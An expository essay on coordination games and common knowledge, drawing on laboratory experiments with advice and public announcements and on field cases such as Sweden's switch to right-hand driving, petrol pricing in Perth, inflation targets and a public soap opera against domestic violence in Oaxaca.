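If everybody chooses the same number, nobody gains by changing alone. Choosing one lower saves a player 10 cents but loses her 20 because it lowers the minimum, and choosing one higher costs her 10 cents and gains her nothing. The game therefore has seven equilibria, which pay from 70 cents each at 1 to $1.30 each at 7. Everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7, but 1 is the only choice that pays the same whatever the others do.

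Each step up costs a player 10 cents and earns her 20 cents only if everyone else goes at least as high, so it is worth taking if she thinks the chance of that is above one half. With one partner, she needs to be 50 per cent sure that the partner will go that high. If she treats the others' choices as independent, she needs to be 84 per cent sure of each person in a group of five, 91 per cent in a group of eight and 95 per cent in a group of fifteen.

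John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed in 1990 that large groups coordinate badly. In their experiment, as Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit report it, seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds each. No group ever had a minimum above 4, and none kept its minimum above 1 for more than three rounds. In two groups the minimum was 1 in every round.

When Blume and Ortmann ran the game with four groups of nine, about 80 per cent of the players took the risk of choosing 7 in the first round. But if nine people each choose 7 with probability 0.8, all nine do so only 13 per cent of the time. In three of the four groups somebody chose 1, so everyone who had chosen 7 earned only 10 cents, and the others soon lowered their numbers.

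Two people can do much better, at least if they stay together. *You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012) reports that in the 1990 experiment, fixed pairs learned to coordinate on 7, while players who changed partners every round never settled on any number.

### Advice handed down to the next group

In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (2009), Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher tried to help larger groups by giving them advice from earlier players. Eight people played ten rounds, then eight new people replaced them. Each departing player could write any advice she liked for her successor. She received her own winnings plus an amount equal to her successor's, so she had good reason to advise well.

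The experimenters passed on the advice in three ways. Some players privately received their own predecessor's advice. Others received a sheet with the advice of all eight predecessors and knew that everyone had the same sheet. In the third version, the experimenter also read the sheet aloud.

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit report that advice led groups to coordinate on 7, the best equilibrium, only when everyone received all of it and also heard it read aloud. Groups with private advice did not reach that equilibrium, and groups that received identical advice sheets but did not hear them read aloud fell to the worst one.

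Devetag and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, the sheets already created common knowledge, but a player could still wonder whether all the others had read the sheet and paid attention to it. Reading it aloud reduced that doubt. In terms of common *p*-belief, it raised *p*, and a player in a group of eight needs *p* to be high.

The players wrote the message, however, so it varied. A group that had fallen to 1 had little reason to recommend 7, and many players did advise their successors to choose the safe number. Poor results could therefore lead to cautious advice, which led to more poor results. When one successful group advised the next, the second group's success was due to both the good advice and the public reading.

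### The same recommendation on paper and aloud

Chaudhuri and Tirnud Paichayontvijit later kept the advice from changing by having the experimenters write it, in *Recommended play and performance bonuses in the minimum effort coordination game* (2010). Players in groups of five each chose one of seven numbers from 1.1 to 1.7. The payoffs again made a higher number worth choosing only if a player was 50 per cent confident that everybody else would go as high.

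After five rounds, each player received a sheet recommending 1.7 in every round. According to the sheet, everyone would earn 85 cents if they all followed the advice, and less if even one person did not. All the players knew that the sheets were identical. In about half of the sessions with a recommendation, the experimenter also read the sheet aloud. The players then continued for ten more rounds without another reminder.

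Some people stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new group every round. The table shows how often all five chose the top number.

| | Fixed groups | Changing groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the recommendation** | 1% | 0% |
| **Recommendation on identical sheets** | 56% | 8% |
| **Sheets also read aloud** | 88% | 5% |

Fixed groups that had the recommendation only on sheets ended up at one of the two lowest numbers in 22 per cent of rounds, while fixed groups that heard it read aloud never fell below the second-highest number. In changing groups, both forms of the recommendation raised choices at first, but they soon declined again.

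Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit also paid players to predict the average choice in the next round. Before the recommendation, 17 per cent of people in fixed groups predicted the top number. Afterwards, 63 per cent of those who received the recommendation only on a sheet did, compared with 83 per cent of those who also heard it. The difference in predictions was not statistically significant, although the difference in how the groups played was large.

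A modest change in confidence can have that effect when one person can spoil the result. If five people each choose the top number with probability 0.63, all five choose it 10 per cent of the time. If the probability rises to 0.83, all five choose it 39 per cent of the time.

Staying together helps because a player can afford to lose money for a round to show that she is willing to aim high. If the same four people see this and respond, she earns the money back. If the groups change, those four will have moved to other groups. Cautious players also do more damage in changing groups. Suppose one person in a session of 20 always chooses the lowest number. In fixed groups she ruins the game for four people. If groups of five are redrawn at random each round, each of the other 19 people has a 91 per cent chance of meeting her at least once in ten rounds.

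The most effective remedy for groups whose members changed was a bonus. Each player received an extra 50 cents whenever all five chose the highest number, and the experimenter announced this aloud. With the bonus, the minimum was one of the two highest numbers in 66 per cent of rounds and never the lowest. The bonus made the highest number less risky as well as more profitable. A player deciding between the highest and lowest numbers needed to be only 27 per cent confident that the other four would all choose the highest.

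In another session, players in changing groups learned about the same bonus from identical sheets that nobody read aloud. They did no better than players who had received only a recommendation. This suggests that the effect of a bonus also depends on players being confident that the others have paid attention to it. But the session had only 15 participants, and Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit left it out of their main analysis and ran no others like it.

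The difference between fixed and changing groups appeared again when two-person teams replaced individuals. Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and So (2015), in *Team versus individual behavior in the minimum effort coordination game*, found that teams did at least as well as individuals in fixed groups, but had widespread coordination failures when the groups changed.

### Publicity matters less in pairs

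A recommendation may not need to be so public when only two people play. In the stag hunt in *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, the recommendation worked whether it was common knowledge or only "almost common knowledge", the term Chaudhuri and his colleagues used for advice on identical sheets. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit put the success rate at more than 90 per cent of pairs, which left little room for greater publicity to improve it.

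Devetag and colleagues gave players advice without saying that anyone else had received it. Ninety students in Rome played the minimum-effort game in pairs, with a new partner in each of 13 rounds. The payoffs followed Blume and Ortmann's rule but were ten times as large and in euros, and the students received their earnings from one round picked at random. After three rounds, most of them received a suggestion to pick 7, with the explanation that both players would then earn the maximum of 13 euros.

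One set of students saw the suggestion on their own screens, without being told whether anyone else had seen it. The experimenter read it aloud to a second set. A third set saw it on their screens and had to click "send" to pass it on to their partner. Each then saw the partner's copy arrive, clicked "read", and received a notice that the partner had received the copy they sent. These students therefore knew that their partner had the suggestion, but they didn't know everything that a public announcement would have told them.

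| Advice to pick 7 | People | Average forecast of others' choices | Average choice in round 4 | Both chose 7, rounds 4 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 16 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 13.8% |
| **On each player's screen** | 30 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 27.3% |
| **Read aloud** | 18 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 28.8% |
| **Exchanged by partners** | 26 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 52.0% |

Showing advice on each player's own screen doubled the success rate. Announcing it publicly by reading it aloud worked no better, and exchanging it worked best. Devetag and colleagues had expected success to rise with each added level of knowledge, which would have made the public announcement the most effective.

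The comparison is uneven because the experimenter read the advice aloud only once, before round 4, while the advice appeared on screen before every round and partners exchanged it every round. By the last round, players who had heard it aloud had played nine rounds without a reminder. But repetition cannot explain the results in round 4, when 80 per cent of the players who had exchanged advice chose 7, compared with 60 per cent of those who had just heard it aloud. Players with private advice did almost as well as those who had heard it aloud.

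Players who saw the advice privately, on their own screens, probably assumed that the others had received it too, as Devetag and colleagues conclude. These players expected higher numbers from the others than players without advice did, and they expected the others to make similarly optimistic forecasts. They would have had little reason to do so if they had thought they were the only ones advised. Their assumption was natural, because the experimenter had read opening instructions to the whole room saying that further instructions would appear on everybody's monitor.

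Exchanging messages did more than add a level of knowledge. Devetag and colleagues suggest that it also created a sense of mutual commitment, in which receivers trusted senders to follow the advice and senders felt that receivers would expect them to. The message also came from the one person whose choice mattered to the receiver in that round, while the public reading was addressed to the whole room. The result is surprising because nobody could continue without clicking "send", so the click gave no information about what the sender meant to do.

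These results are weaker evidence against a benefit from publicity than they may appear in the table. Only 18 people, in two sessions, heard the advice aloud. The statistical tests treated every choice as independent, although each person made ten choices and repeatedly met the same people. With so small a sample, the tests could easily have missed a real advantage from reading the advice aloud. But the experiment shows that people can benefit from advice without any assurance that it is common knowledge. The theory predicts this for a pair, since each player needs only 50 per cent confidence in the other.

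### When every player makes an announcement

An experimenter's recommendation always names one strategy. If the players make the announcements themselves, everybody may learn that they disagree.

Blume and Ortmann had groups of nine play eight rounds of the minimum-effort game. In eight groups, each player sent a number from 1 to 7 before every round, and everyone then saw how many players had sent each number. The messages were cheap talk but completely public. Players in four other groups could not send messages.

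Messages made no detectable difference to the first round, in which about 80 per cent of players chose 7 with or without them. Of those who announced 7 in the first round, 86 per cent chose it. At that rate, if all nine members of a group announced 7, they would all choose it only about one time in four.

Messages helped more as the game went on. By the end, a majority chose 7 in six of the eight groups with messages and in none of the four without. Blume and Ortmann think players may have used the messages to negotiate. After a bad round, players with messages could announce 7 again and recover, while players without them had only the bad result to guide them. Half of the players who could send messages tried more than one.

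One person can spoil the result for everybody in this game, so a majority is a lenient standard. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit read the same experiment less favourably, noting that only one group had all nine players choose 7 in every round. The earnings support both readings. Players in the groups without messages averaged between $4.23 and $4.90, less than the $5.60 they would have earned if everybody had played safe throughout. With messages, the group averages ranged from $3.90 to the maximum of $10.40. Six of these eight groups averaged more than $7, but one averaged less than any group without messages.

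In the two groups that did not converge on 7, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number, while others announced 1 and chose it. Aumann's objection applies here, since a player always does at least as well when the others aim high, whatever she intends to do herself. Blume and Ortmann also note that a unanimous set of messages may be credible, but it is unclear what a mixed set means. If eight players announce 7 and one announces 1, everyone can see that the group has a weak link, and that the others have seen it too.

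They also tested a game in which payoffs depended on the group's median number instead of its minimum, so that one cautious player could not lower everyone else's payoff. Messages helped from the first round, raising the share of players who aimed for the best equilibrium from 29 to 54 per cent. However, the median game had different payoffs, and fewer players aimed for the best equilibrium without messages than in the minimum game, which left more room for improvement.

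### How people recognise what is public

In the minimum-effort experiments, the advice players received varied in source and wording as well as in publicity. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues varied the levels of knowledge more directly in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), using a story about a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work together for a larger one, which they would get only if both chose to. Their four experiments had 1,033 participants in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

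Some participants knew they could profit by working with a partner, but not whether the partner knew this too. A messenger told others that their partner knew, or that their partner also knew that they knew. In the most public version, a loudspeaker broadcast the news to both. People were more willing to risk working together after the broadcast than after any of the more limited messages. The news described the available profits but did not recommend a strategy. Publicity alone, without a recommender's authority, therefore seems able to make people more willing to rely on each other.

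Other studies have produced similar results with a stag hunt. In one that De Freitas and colleagues describe, participants imagined themselves as hunters and were more likely to go after the large animal when a public smoke signal revealed it than when they learned of it through a series of one-way messages.

Nobody in these experiments could have worked through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who worked on the 2014 study, offers an explanation in his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* and in related articles. *From Game Theory to Gossip* uses the story of the emperor's new clothes. When the boy said the emperor was naked, he told the crowd nothing new about the emperor, but he turned what each of them could see into common knowledge.

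According to Pinker, people seldom need to spell out the levels of "I know that you know". They sense that a fact is "out there", and in the clearest cases they can see that everybody is watching the same event (Association for Psychological Science, *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*). Pinker thinks people constantly track whether information has become common knowledge, but usually without being aware of it (Harvard University, *Why is your head not exploding?*, 2025).

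The 2014 study did not show that people infer one another's beliefs from a public event. De Freitas, Pinker and colleagues point out that a public signal could trigger coordination directly, as the full moon does when corals release their eggs and sperm together without thinking about what other corals know.

To test the missing step, they asked people to judge the beliefs of characters in short stories. In one story, Edward and Sally both see a car crash in front of them. In another version, Sally hears about the crash from her roommate, who adds that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know she has heard. Participants rated how sure they were that the characters held various beliefs. These ranged from simple beliefs about the crash to beliefs about beliefs with up to six further layers.

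When the characters had seen the event together, participants were on average 88 per cent sure that the characters knew about it. Their average confidence was 76, 74 and 73 per cent for beliefs with two, four and six further layers. It should have fallen much faster if people had worked out each layer separately. For the public event, 63 per cent said that beliefs of any depth would be justified. The results were similar when participants watched animated videos instead of reading stories.

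Some participants also made the opposite mistake. When only Sally knew that both of them knew about the crash, 23 per cent still thought beliefs of any depth would be justified. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to the common error of assuming that everyone knows what we know. The students in Rome who saw advice on their own screens and expected others to follow it may have made a similar assumption, though theirs was correct.

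### Group size, risk, agreement and repetition

Group size can explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. Suppose a player with an identical sheet thinks that each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of reading and following it. In a pair, that is well above the 50 per cent she needs. In a group of five, the chance that all four others will follow it is 66 per cent, which is enough. In a group of eight, it is 48 per cent, so she should play safe. If hearing the sheet read aloud raises her confidence in each person to 98 per cent, the chance in the group of eight rises to 87 per cent.

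These figures are invented, but they match the pattern. Identical sheets were enough for most pairs in the stag hunt, worked about half the time in fixed groups of five, and failed in groups of eight. Reading aloud made little difference to the pairs but a big difference to the larger fixed groups.

Group size cannot explain why reading the recommendation aloud had no effect in groups of five whose members kept changing. Players in these groups needed as much confidence in four other people as players in fixed groups did, and about half of them predicted the top number after either form of the recommendation. Publicity may get a group to try a better equilibrium once, but the players need a way to recover if somebody then plays safe. Fixed groups can recover by continuing to choose high numbers, and Blume and Ortmann's groups could also send new messages. People who hear a single announcement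 and keep changing partners have neither way to recover.

Risk also matters. With the bonus, players needed less confidence in each other, and it succeeded in the same changing groups where a recommendation had failed. The two remedies are partly interchangeable, since an organiser can either make people more confident in each other or reduce what they lose if they are wrong.

Agreement about the advice matters because publicity makes doubts as visible as encouragement. A recommendation to choose 7 gives everyone the same target, but from eight pieces of conflicting advice, or a tally with a few low numbers, everyone learns that some of the others may hold back. Reading such advice aloud could do more harm than giving it privately, although none of these experiments tested this by varying how public the conflicting advice was.

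Other differences are harder to separate. People who hear the experimenter read a sheet aloud receive the advice twice, and the repetition or the experimenter's voice may make them take it more seriously, regardless of what the others know. In Rome, the most successful condition combined knowledge of the partner's advice with something like a promise. Chaudhuri and his colleagues found the strongest effects of publicity in fixed groups of five and eight, while Devetag and colleagues found none in pairs with changing partners, so the two lines of research differ in both group size and matching.

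An experimenter could remove most of these problems by showing every player the same advice on screen in every round and changing only one sentence, about whether the other players can see it too. Running that test in pairs and in groups of eight, with fixed and changing partners, would show how much of the effect comes from publicity.

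## Announcements and focal points observed outside the laboratory

Announcements by governments, oil companies and banks seldom have a control group. They also come with laws, money and advertising, so something other than the announcement could usually have changed people's behavior.

### Sweden changes sides of the road

At 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, Swedish drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right. The country had about two million motor vehicles, according to *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, by the American highway official Baldwin. In a referendum twelve years earlier, 83 per cent of voters had chosen to stay on the left. Parliament nevertheless approved the change in May 1963, by almost six votes to one, and the government appointed a commission to plan it.

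Drivers could not act on the plan during the next four years, even if they knew about it. A driver who kept right while everyone else kept left would meet someone head-on, however much she approved of the change, and so would a driver who kept left after the others had switched. The drivers all had to switch at the same time, but almost any time would have worked. The commission picked early September because schools would just have opened, and it could use them, along with employers and the mass media, to remind people of the new rule in the weeks after the switch.

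By the day of the switch, it was hard to have missed the news. Every household had received a 32-page pamphlet. The magazine Popular Science also describes cups, socks and underwear bearing the campaign's letter H, and a song called "Keep to the right, Svensson" that reached number five in the Swedish charts. Anyone on the road at 4.50 had to stop, cross to the other side and wait there until five. Crews had painted the new road markings in white, and drivers were told to follow the old yellow ones until the switch and the white ones afterwards. The planners decided against training people beforehand. In simulations, drivers who had switched from left to right and back again made more mistakes than those who had never tried driving on the right.

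Police recorded 157 accidents across the country that day, far fewer than usual, and only a few were serious. That is good evidence of coordination, because very few dissenters can ruin such a plan. If one driver in a hundred had kept to the left, someone who passed 100 oncoming cars would have had a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one on her own side. Still, a survey for the commission found that the average driver had forgotten and slipped back to the left at least once, and pedestrians kept looking the wrong way before stepping off the kerb.

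The danger of hitting oncoming traffic seems a better explanation for why drivers switched to the right than fear of the police, though the law also required it. McAdams and Nadler had this sort of rule in mind when they argued that law can work by making one outcome focal. The nearly 150,000 volunteers who stood at busy crossings to remind people of the rule had no police powers. The act of parliament probably still mattered because it removed doubt about what other drivers would do. After such a heavy defeat in the referendum, a mere suggestion to change sides would have left each driver unsure who else would follow it. Two months after the switch, 57 per cent of people polled were in favour and only 20 per cent were against.

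The announcement was also not enough to make the plan workable. The change cost $120 million, of which about 5 per cent went on information and training. More than half went on vehicles, mainly because buses needed doors on the other side, and most of the rest went on roads, signs and signals.

The accident record over a longer period is harder to read. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015), a volume of official Swedish statistics, gives these figures for people killed on the roads:

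| Year | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | 1,313 | 1,313 | 1,077 | 1,262 | 1,275 | 1,307 |

Swedes drove on the right for only the last four months of 1967, though people often credit the switch with that year's drop of 236 in road deaths. If deaths are spread evenly over the year, those months would normally have had about 440, so the switch would have had to prevent more than half of them to account for the whole drop. Some of the improvement probably came earlier, because new rules from 1 January required pedestrians to obey traffic signals and drivers to give way to people crossing on green.

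The switch to driving on the other side of the road came with lower speed limits, including 40 kilometres an hour instead of 50 in towns, and drivers were nervous. Wilde, Robertson and Pless, in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, present the argument that drivers in countries that made such a switch were extra careful until they found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. That would explain why road deaths rose again.

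Roesel (2017) argues in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety* that the switch also had a lasting benefit. Almost all Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so while Sweden drove on the left, drivers sat by the kerb and had a poor view when overtaking. Roesel matched Sweden with other European countries using the years after 1967, when they all drove on the right in left-hand-drive cars, and then compared their records from before the switch. He estimates that right-hand traffic cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30 per cent, and that switching sooner would have prevented over 4,000 deaths between 1953 and 1966. Because the number of cars was growing, yearly totals could have stayed about the same even with a lower risk per car.

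If he is right, one side of the road was better for Sweden than the other, and the country had spent years in the worse equilibrium, much like the poorer of Myerson's two islands. No driver could have escaped it by switching sides alone.

### Petrol prices in Perth

Companies that tell one another what to charge are usually breaking the law, but they can still post a price and see who follows. When sellers keep prices high this way, without an explicit agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, used about 14 years of daily prices from every petrol station in Perth, Western Australia, to trace how tacit collusion developed there.

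BP, Caltex, Coles and Woolworths ran about two-thirds of the stations, and BP was the largest chain. Under a state scheme called Fuelwatch, every station had to submit its next day's price by 2 p.m. and then charge exactly that price for 24 hours. The government published all the prices online to help motorists shop around, but this also let each chain see all its rivals' prices.

Petrol prices in Perth moved in cycles, jumping by about 11 cents a litre and then falling a little each day until the next jump. A chain that raises prices alone charges more than its rivals until they follow, so chains that want higher prices want to raise them on the same day. Any day of the week would work. Before April 2009, jumps happened on every day of the week, and a cycle could last from one to five weeks.

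That month BP restarted the price cycle, which a swing in world oil prices had interrupted, by raising its prices on a Wednesday. The other chains followed on Thursday, and this pattern lasted about four months. Then Caltex moved its increases to Friday, and every other chain except BP did the same. BP kept raising its prices on Wednesdays until November, which left them 10 to 15 per cent above its rivals' for two days each week. When BP also moved to Friday, the cycle broke down.

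In March 2010 BP skipped its usual Wednesday price rise for one week and raised prices at 38 of its stations on Thursday instead. The next week, BP went back to leading on Wednesday with some of its stations, while Caltex, Coles and Woolworths raised prices on Thursday. About ten weeks later, BP skipped Wednesday again. Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday, evidently because they did not yet trust Thursday without BP's lead, but in the next two trials they raised prices on Thursday. BP ran several more trials and stopped leading altogether in August 2012. From then on the chains raised prices together on Thursdays, although each had to commit the afternoon before without seeing the others' choices.

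BP also led its rivals to a standard daily cut of exactly 2 cents. By January 2012, between 67 and 94 per cent of each big chain's stations were making this cut. Six such cuts lowered the price by 12 cents before the next jump, so the week's average was 6 cents below Thursday's price, and raising Thursday's price by a cent raised every other day's price by a cent too. BP's Wednesday stations could raise Thursday's price because, in at least nine weeks out of ten, each chain's typical Thursday price matched the one they had posted. Between March 2010 and July 2012, BP gradually increased the margin in that price from 14.2 cents to 17 cents.

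The habit continued without its leader. After August 2012 the chains' Thursday prices matched less exactly, but a station that was 2 cents too high on Thursday would usually cut its price by 4 cents on Friday and be back in line. A chain could therefore try a slightly higher price at little risk. Thursday margins kept rising, from about 16 cents to 19 cents by January 2015.

The average margin over the whole day-to-day cycle was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents after it. Margins were also growing in other Australian cities. Allowing for this, Byrne and de Roos estimated the extra increase in Perth at up to 3.49 cents, or 64 per cent. The estimate falls to 1 cent, or 19 per cent, over a longer comparison period.

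The sellers faced more than a pure coordination problem, because petrol buyers switch readily and a station could gain a lot of custom on any one day by undercutting its rivals. Restraint was presumably self-enforcing because rivals would see a price cut and respond. The prospect of that response could sustain many patterns of restraint, and BP's prices made one of them focal. Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out telephone calls between the companies, but an agreement by telephone would fit badly with the week in which Coles and Woolworths failed to raise their prices on Thursday.

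Fuelwatch is the other possible cause. Byrne later compared Perth with Melbourne, where stations could change their prices during the day and a similar shift took nearly five years. In UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, he attributes Perth's quicker and smoother change to the once-a-day rule, which stopped the chains from competing over when to change prices within the day. Two cities are a small sample, but a rule that makes prices public and simultaneous is close to what a theorist would design to help people coordinate.

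In Norway, one petrol chain publicly announced a change to its pricing policy, and the market moved to a new pattern in which changes in recommended prices signalled when prices would next jump.

### A legal maximum as a shared price

Sellers may not need a leader to coordinate their prices if the government has already published a number they can use. In the 1980s, many American states capped the interest rates banks could charge on credit cards. In *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, which first appeared in 2001, the economists Knittel and Stango asked whether banks had used the cap as a common price, although the law set it only as a maximum.

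Suppose the law caps interest rates at 18 per cent and competition would bring them down to 15. The banks would all be better off if they could agree on 16, 17 or 17.5, but they cannot discuss which to choose. The cap stands out because it is the only rate written in the law. No bank can charge more, so one that charges 18 need not wonder whether the others are aiming higher.

Most of the card issuers that Knittel and Stango studied faced a state cap on interest rates, and well over half charged exactly the maximum. That alone is little proof of collusion, because a bank that would have liked to charge 20 per cent has to charge 18 if that is the cap. Knittel and Stango therefore built a statistical model to separate these banks from those that could have been expected to charge less. They found that a significant proportion of issuers matched a cap that did not bind them. According to *Price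 ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion* (2001), such collusion was common in the early 1980s and became harder to sustain as the market became national.

The decline is what one would expect if the caps had served as a focal point. After a 1978 Supreme Court decision, state caps constrained out-of-state lenders less, and as banks competed across state lines, their rivals no longer all faced the same cap.

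The evidence is weakest for the early 1980s, when collusion appeared most common, because interest rates in general were extremely high and the caps were most likely to bind. The result depends on how well the model estimates what each bank would have charged without a cap, which nobody observed. Banks with similar costs, whose customers did not compare rates, might also have arrived at the same rate independently.

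Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* reports a similar finding for petrol in Canada. The study it describes used weekly prices from 1999 to 2007 to compare cities in the Atlantic provinces that introduced price ceilings with cities in Ontario and Quebec. Ceilings were associated with higher prices. The researchers suggested that sellers had used the ceilings as focal points but could not confirm this without data on individual firms.

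In the laboratory games, successful coordination usually affected only the players. When sellers coordinate on a price, motorists and cardholders pay more, although they are not players in the game. A regulator who publishes a maximum price to protect them may instead be helping the sellers coordinate.

### The 2 per cent inflation target

Central banks publish inflation targets to influence what people expect. A firm deciding how much to raise its prices cares about what its suppliers, workers and competitors will do, and they are in the same position. If they all expect prices to rise by 2 per cent a year, increases of about 2 per cent make sense for each of them, but the same is true of 1 or 4 per cent.

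New Zealand was the first country to adopt a formal inflation target, after more than a decade of inflation usually above 10 per cent. In a television interview in 1988, the finance minister, Roger Douglas, said he was aiming for something like 0 to 1 per cent. Don Brash, who became governor of the central bank that year, later recalled that the figure was more or less arbitrary and was meant to influence the public's expectations. In 1990 the government and the bank agreed on a range of 0 to 2 per cent.

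Canada announced inflation targets in 1991, the United Kingdom in 1992 and Sweden in 1993. Their first targets differed, but over the years most rich countries converged on 2 per cent. The US Federal Reserve adopted it in 2012 and the Bank of Japan in 2013. The European Central Bank, which had long aimed for a rate below but close to 2 per cent, moved to 2 per cent in 2021. Economists can give reasons for a low target above zero. For example, price indices tend to overstate inflation a little, and some inflation leaves more room to cut interest rates in a slump. But these reasons hardly favour 2 per cent over 1.5 or 3, and some economists have argued for 4. Much of the reason the Federal Reserve chose 2 per cent was that other central banks already had.

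Inflation fell both in countries with targets and in those without. In 2003 the economists Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared 20 rich countries, seven of which had adopted targets in the early 1990s. Inflation had dropped further in those seven, but they had also started with higher inflation. Once Ball and Sheridan allowed for that, the targets made no clear difference.

Evidence about expectations is more favourable, at least for investors. In 2010, Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson used bond prices to infer what investors expected inflation to be many years ahead. These long-run expectations moved with each piece of economic news in the United States, which had no official target at the time, but barely moved in Sweden, which had one. Britain had had a target since 1992, but expectations there settled down only after the government gave the Bank of England control over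 interest rates in 1997. Investors seem to have wanted to know who would defend the target before they relied on it.

The main difference between a central bank and the manager who puts up a sign in a department store is that the manager has only the sign, while the bank can raise interest rates until inflation comes down. Inflation expectations near the target may therefore reflect confidence in the bank's actions rather than in other people's response to the announcement.

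In 2015, Saten Kumar and colleagues surveyed managers who set prices in New Zealand, which had had inflation targets for a quarter of a century. Many did not know what the target was, and their inflation forecasts varied widely and were on average well above it. Actual inflation was low, but it is hard to credit the target with coordinating firms whose managers did not know it.

When Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber told randomly chosen American households the Federal Reserve's inflation target, the households lowered their inflation forecasts. But each household received the information privately, so the result concerns persuasion more than coordination.

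In 2022 inflation passed 9 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent in the euro area. Professional forecasters kept their long-run forecasts fairly close to 2 per cent, while households' expectations were less steady. The forecasts are some evidence that the targets anchored expectations, though forecasters who like to stay near the consensus have a reason to rely on a public number, as in Morris and Shin's model. Inflation then fell most of the way back, but central banks had raised interest rates steeply and post-pandemic shortages had eased, so it is unclear how much the announced number contributed.

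### Chwe on rituals and expensive advertisements

The New Zealand managers show how easily a public announcement can fail to reach the public. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that societies go to great trouble to prevent this, and that much ceremony that looks wasteful makes sense as a way of creating common knowledge. The crowd at a coronation or royal procession learns little about the monarch, but people in it can see how many others have come, and that the others can see them. Chwe noted that people often gather in circles for such occasions, which lets everyone see that everyone else is paying attention.

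He applied the same idea to advertising. Ten advertisements that each reach a million different people have the same total audience as one that reaches ten million at once, but only viewers of the single large one know that so many others are watching. That should matter for a product that people want more if others have it too. One of his examples was the Macintosh, which Apple introduced during the 1984 Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. The machine was incompatible with existing computers, so buyers needed some assurance that other people would buy it and that somebody would write software for it.

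Chwe tested the idea with data on American network television in the late 1980s. Networks charged advertisers more per viewer for popular programmes. The companies that paid this premium tended to sell what he called social goods, such as computers, whose appeal depends on other people's choices. Companies selling other goods, such as batteries, more often advertised on less popular programmes.

The pattern fits Chwe's argument, but it has other explanations. The most popular programmes may reach people who watch little else, and some companies may value those viewers more. A firm may also buy an expensive slot to show confidence in its product, whether or not viewers think about one another. Chwe also relied on his own judgement to decide which goods counted as social. His evidence on rituals is weaker, since it consists mainly of well-chosen examples, and a ceremony that moves people could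 change their behaviour without common knowledge. A better test would compare how people respond to the same message in private and in public.

### The same soap opera in private and in public

The political scientist Eric Arias ran such a test in 2013 with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. The message was an audio soap opera against domestic violence. Over four episodes totaling just under an hour, a loving young husband gradually turns violent.

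A man who is thinking of hitting his wife, or a neighbour who is thinking of stepping in, may care what the rest of the village would say. Arias therefore treated the norm as a coordination problem. People speak out against violence more readily if they expect others to do so, so a village where everyone expects silence can stay silent even if many people privately disapprove.

The village had a loudspeaker on the roof of the town hall, but hills kept the sound from reaching some of the houses. Arias used this accident and then chose households at random within each area to receive an invitation:

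| Part of the village | Households he invited | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| **Within reach of the loudspeaker** | Asked to listen together at the cafeteria by the town hall | Could hear the broadcast from home |
| **Beyond its reach** | Received a CD to play at home | Received nothing |

The people who delivered the CDs presented them as an exclusive preview and kept the other copies out of sight, so that listeners would not think their neighbours had one. Over the next few days, interviewers questioned 340 people in 200 households.

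The CD had no detectable effect compared with receiving nothing. Compared with the CD, an invitation to the meeting made people more likely to say that the community saw violence against women as a serious problem, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation. The effect on their own view of whether such violence was common in the village was about half as large and only borderline significant. People invited to the meeting were 16 percentage points more likely to say they would raise their children to share the housework equally. They were 20 points more likely to say they would intervene or call the police if they heard a neighbour beating his wife, and the increase was the same for signing a petition for a support group.

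This is better evidence that publicity matters than anything from Sweden or Perth, because the words were the same in both versions. Characters in the script said that the citizens of Quialana thought beating women was wrong, so people who listened alone also heard a claim about their neighbours' opinions. They seem to have needed some sign that their neighbours had heard it too. The largest effect was on beliefs about the community, which also fits the theory.

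The comparison between the meeting and the CD is not fully random, however. People were invited at random, but whether they were invited to a meeting or to listen to the CD privately depended on the hills. Arias found no important differences between the two areas in the housing records, and the results held when he looked only at homes within 300 metres of the town hall, but the areas could still differ in some hidden way. The broadcast was also the first entertainment the loudspeaker had ever carried, which made it more of an event than a borrowed CD.

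Only about a quarter of the households Arias invited to the meeting sent anyone. Many others listened from home or the street outside, and he grouped everyone by whether they were invited, not whether they came. Households that could simply hear the loudspeaker changed their beliefs about violence much as invited households did, although the evidence that they changed their attitudes and actions was weaker. So a public broadcast can change beliefs without a meeting. Where the meeting had a stronger effect, the reason could be that people were more certain who else had heard the programme, or that they talked on the way home. The evidence is what people told interviewers within days, plus one petition, and the study did not measure violence itself.

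Voters may also need to know what others have heard. Someone who learns that the party in office has misused public money may hesitate to stop supporting it if she thinks she is the only one who knows. In *Does the content and mode of delivery of information matter*, Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) note that campaigns giving citizens such information have a mixed record. They use a field experiment in Mexico to investigate whether spreading the information publicly makes it more effective.

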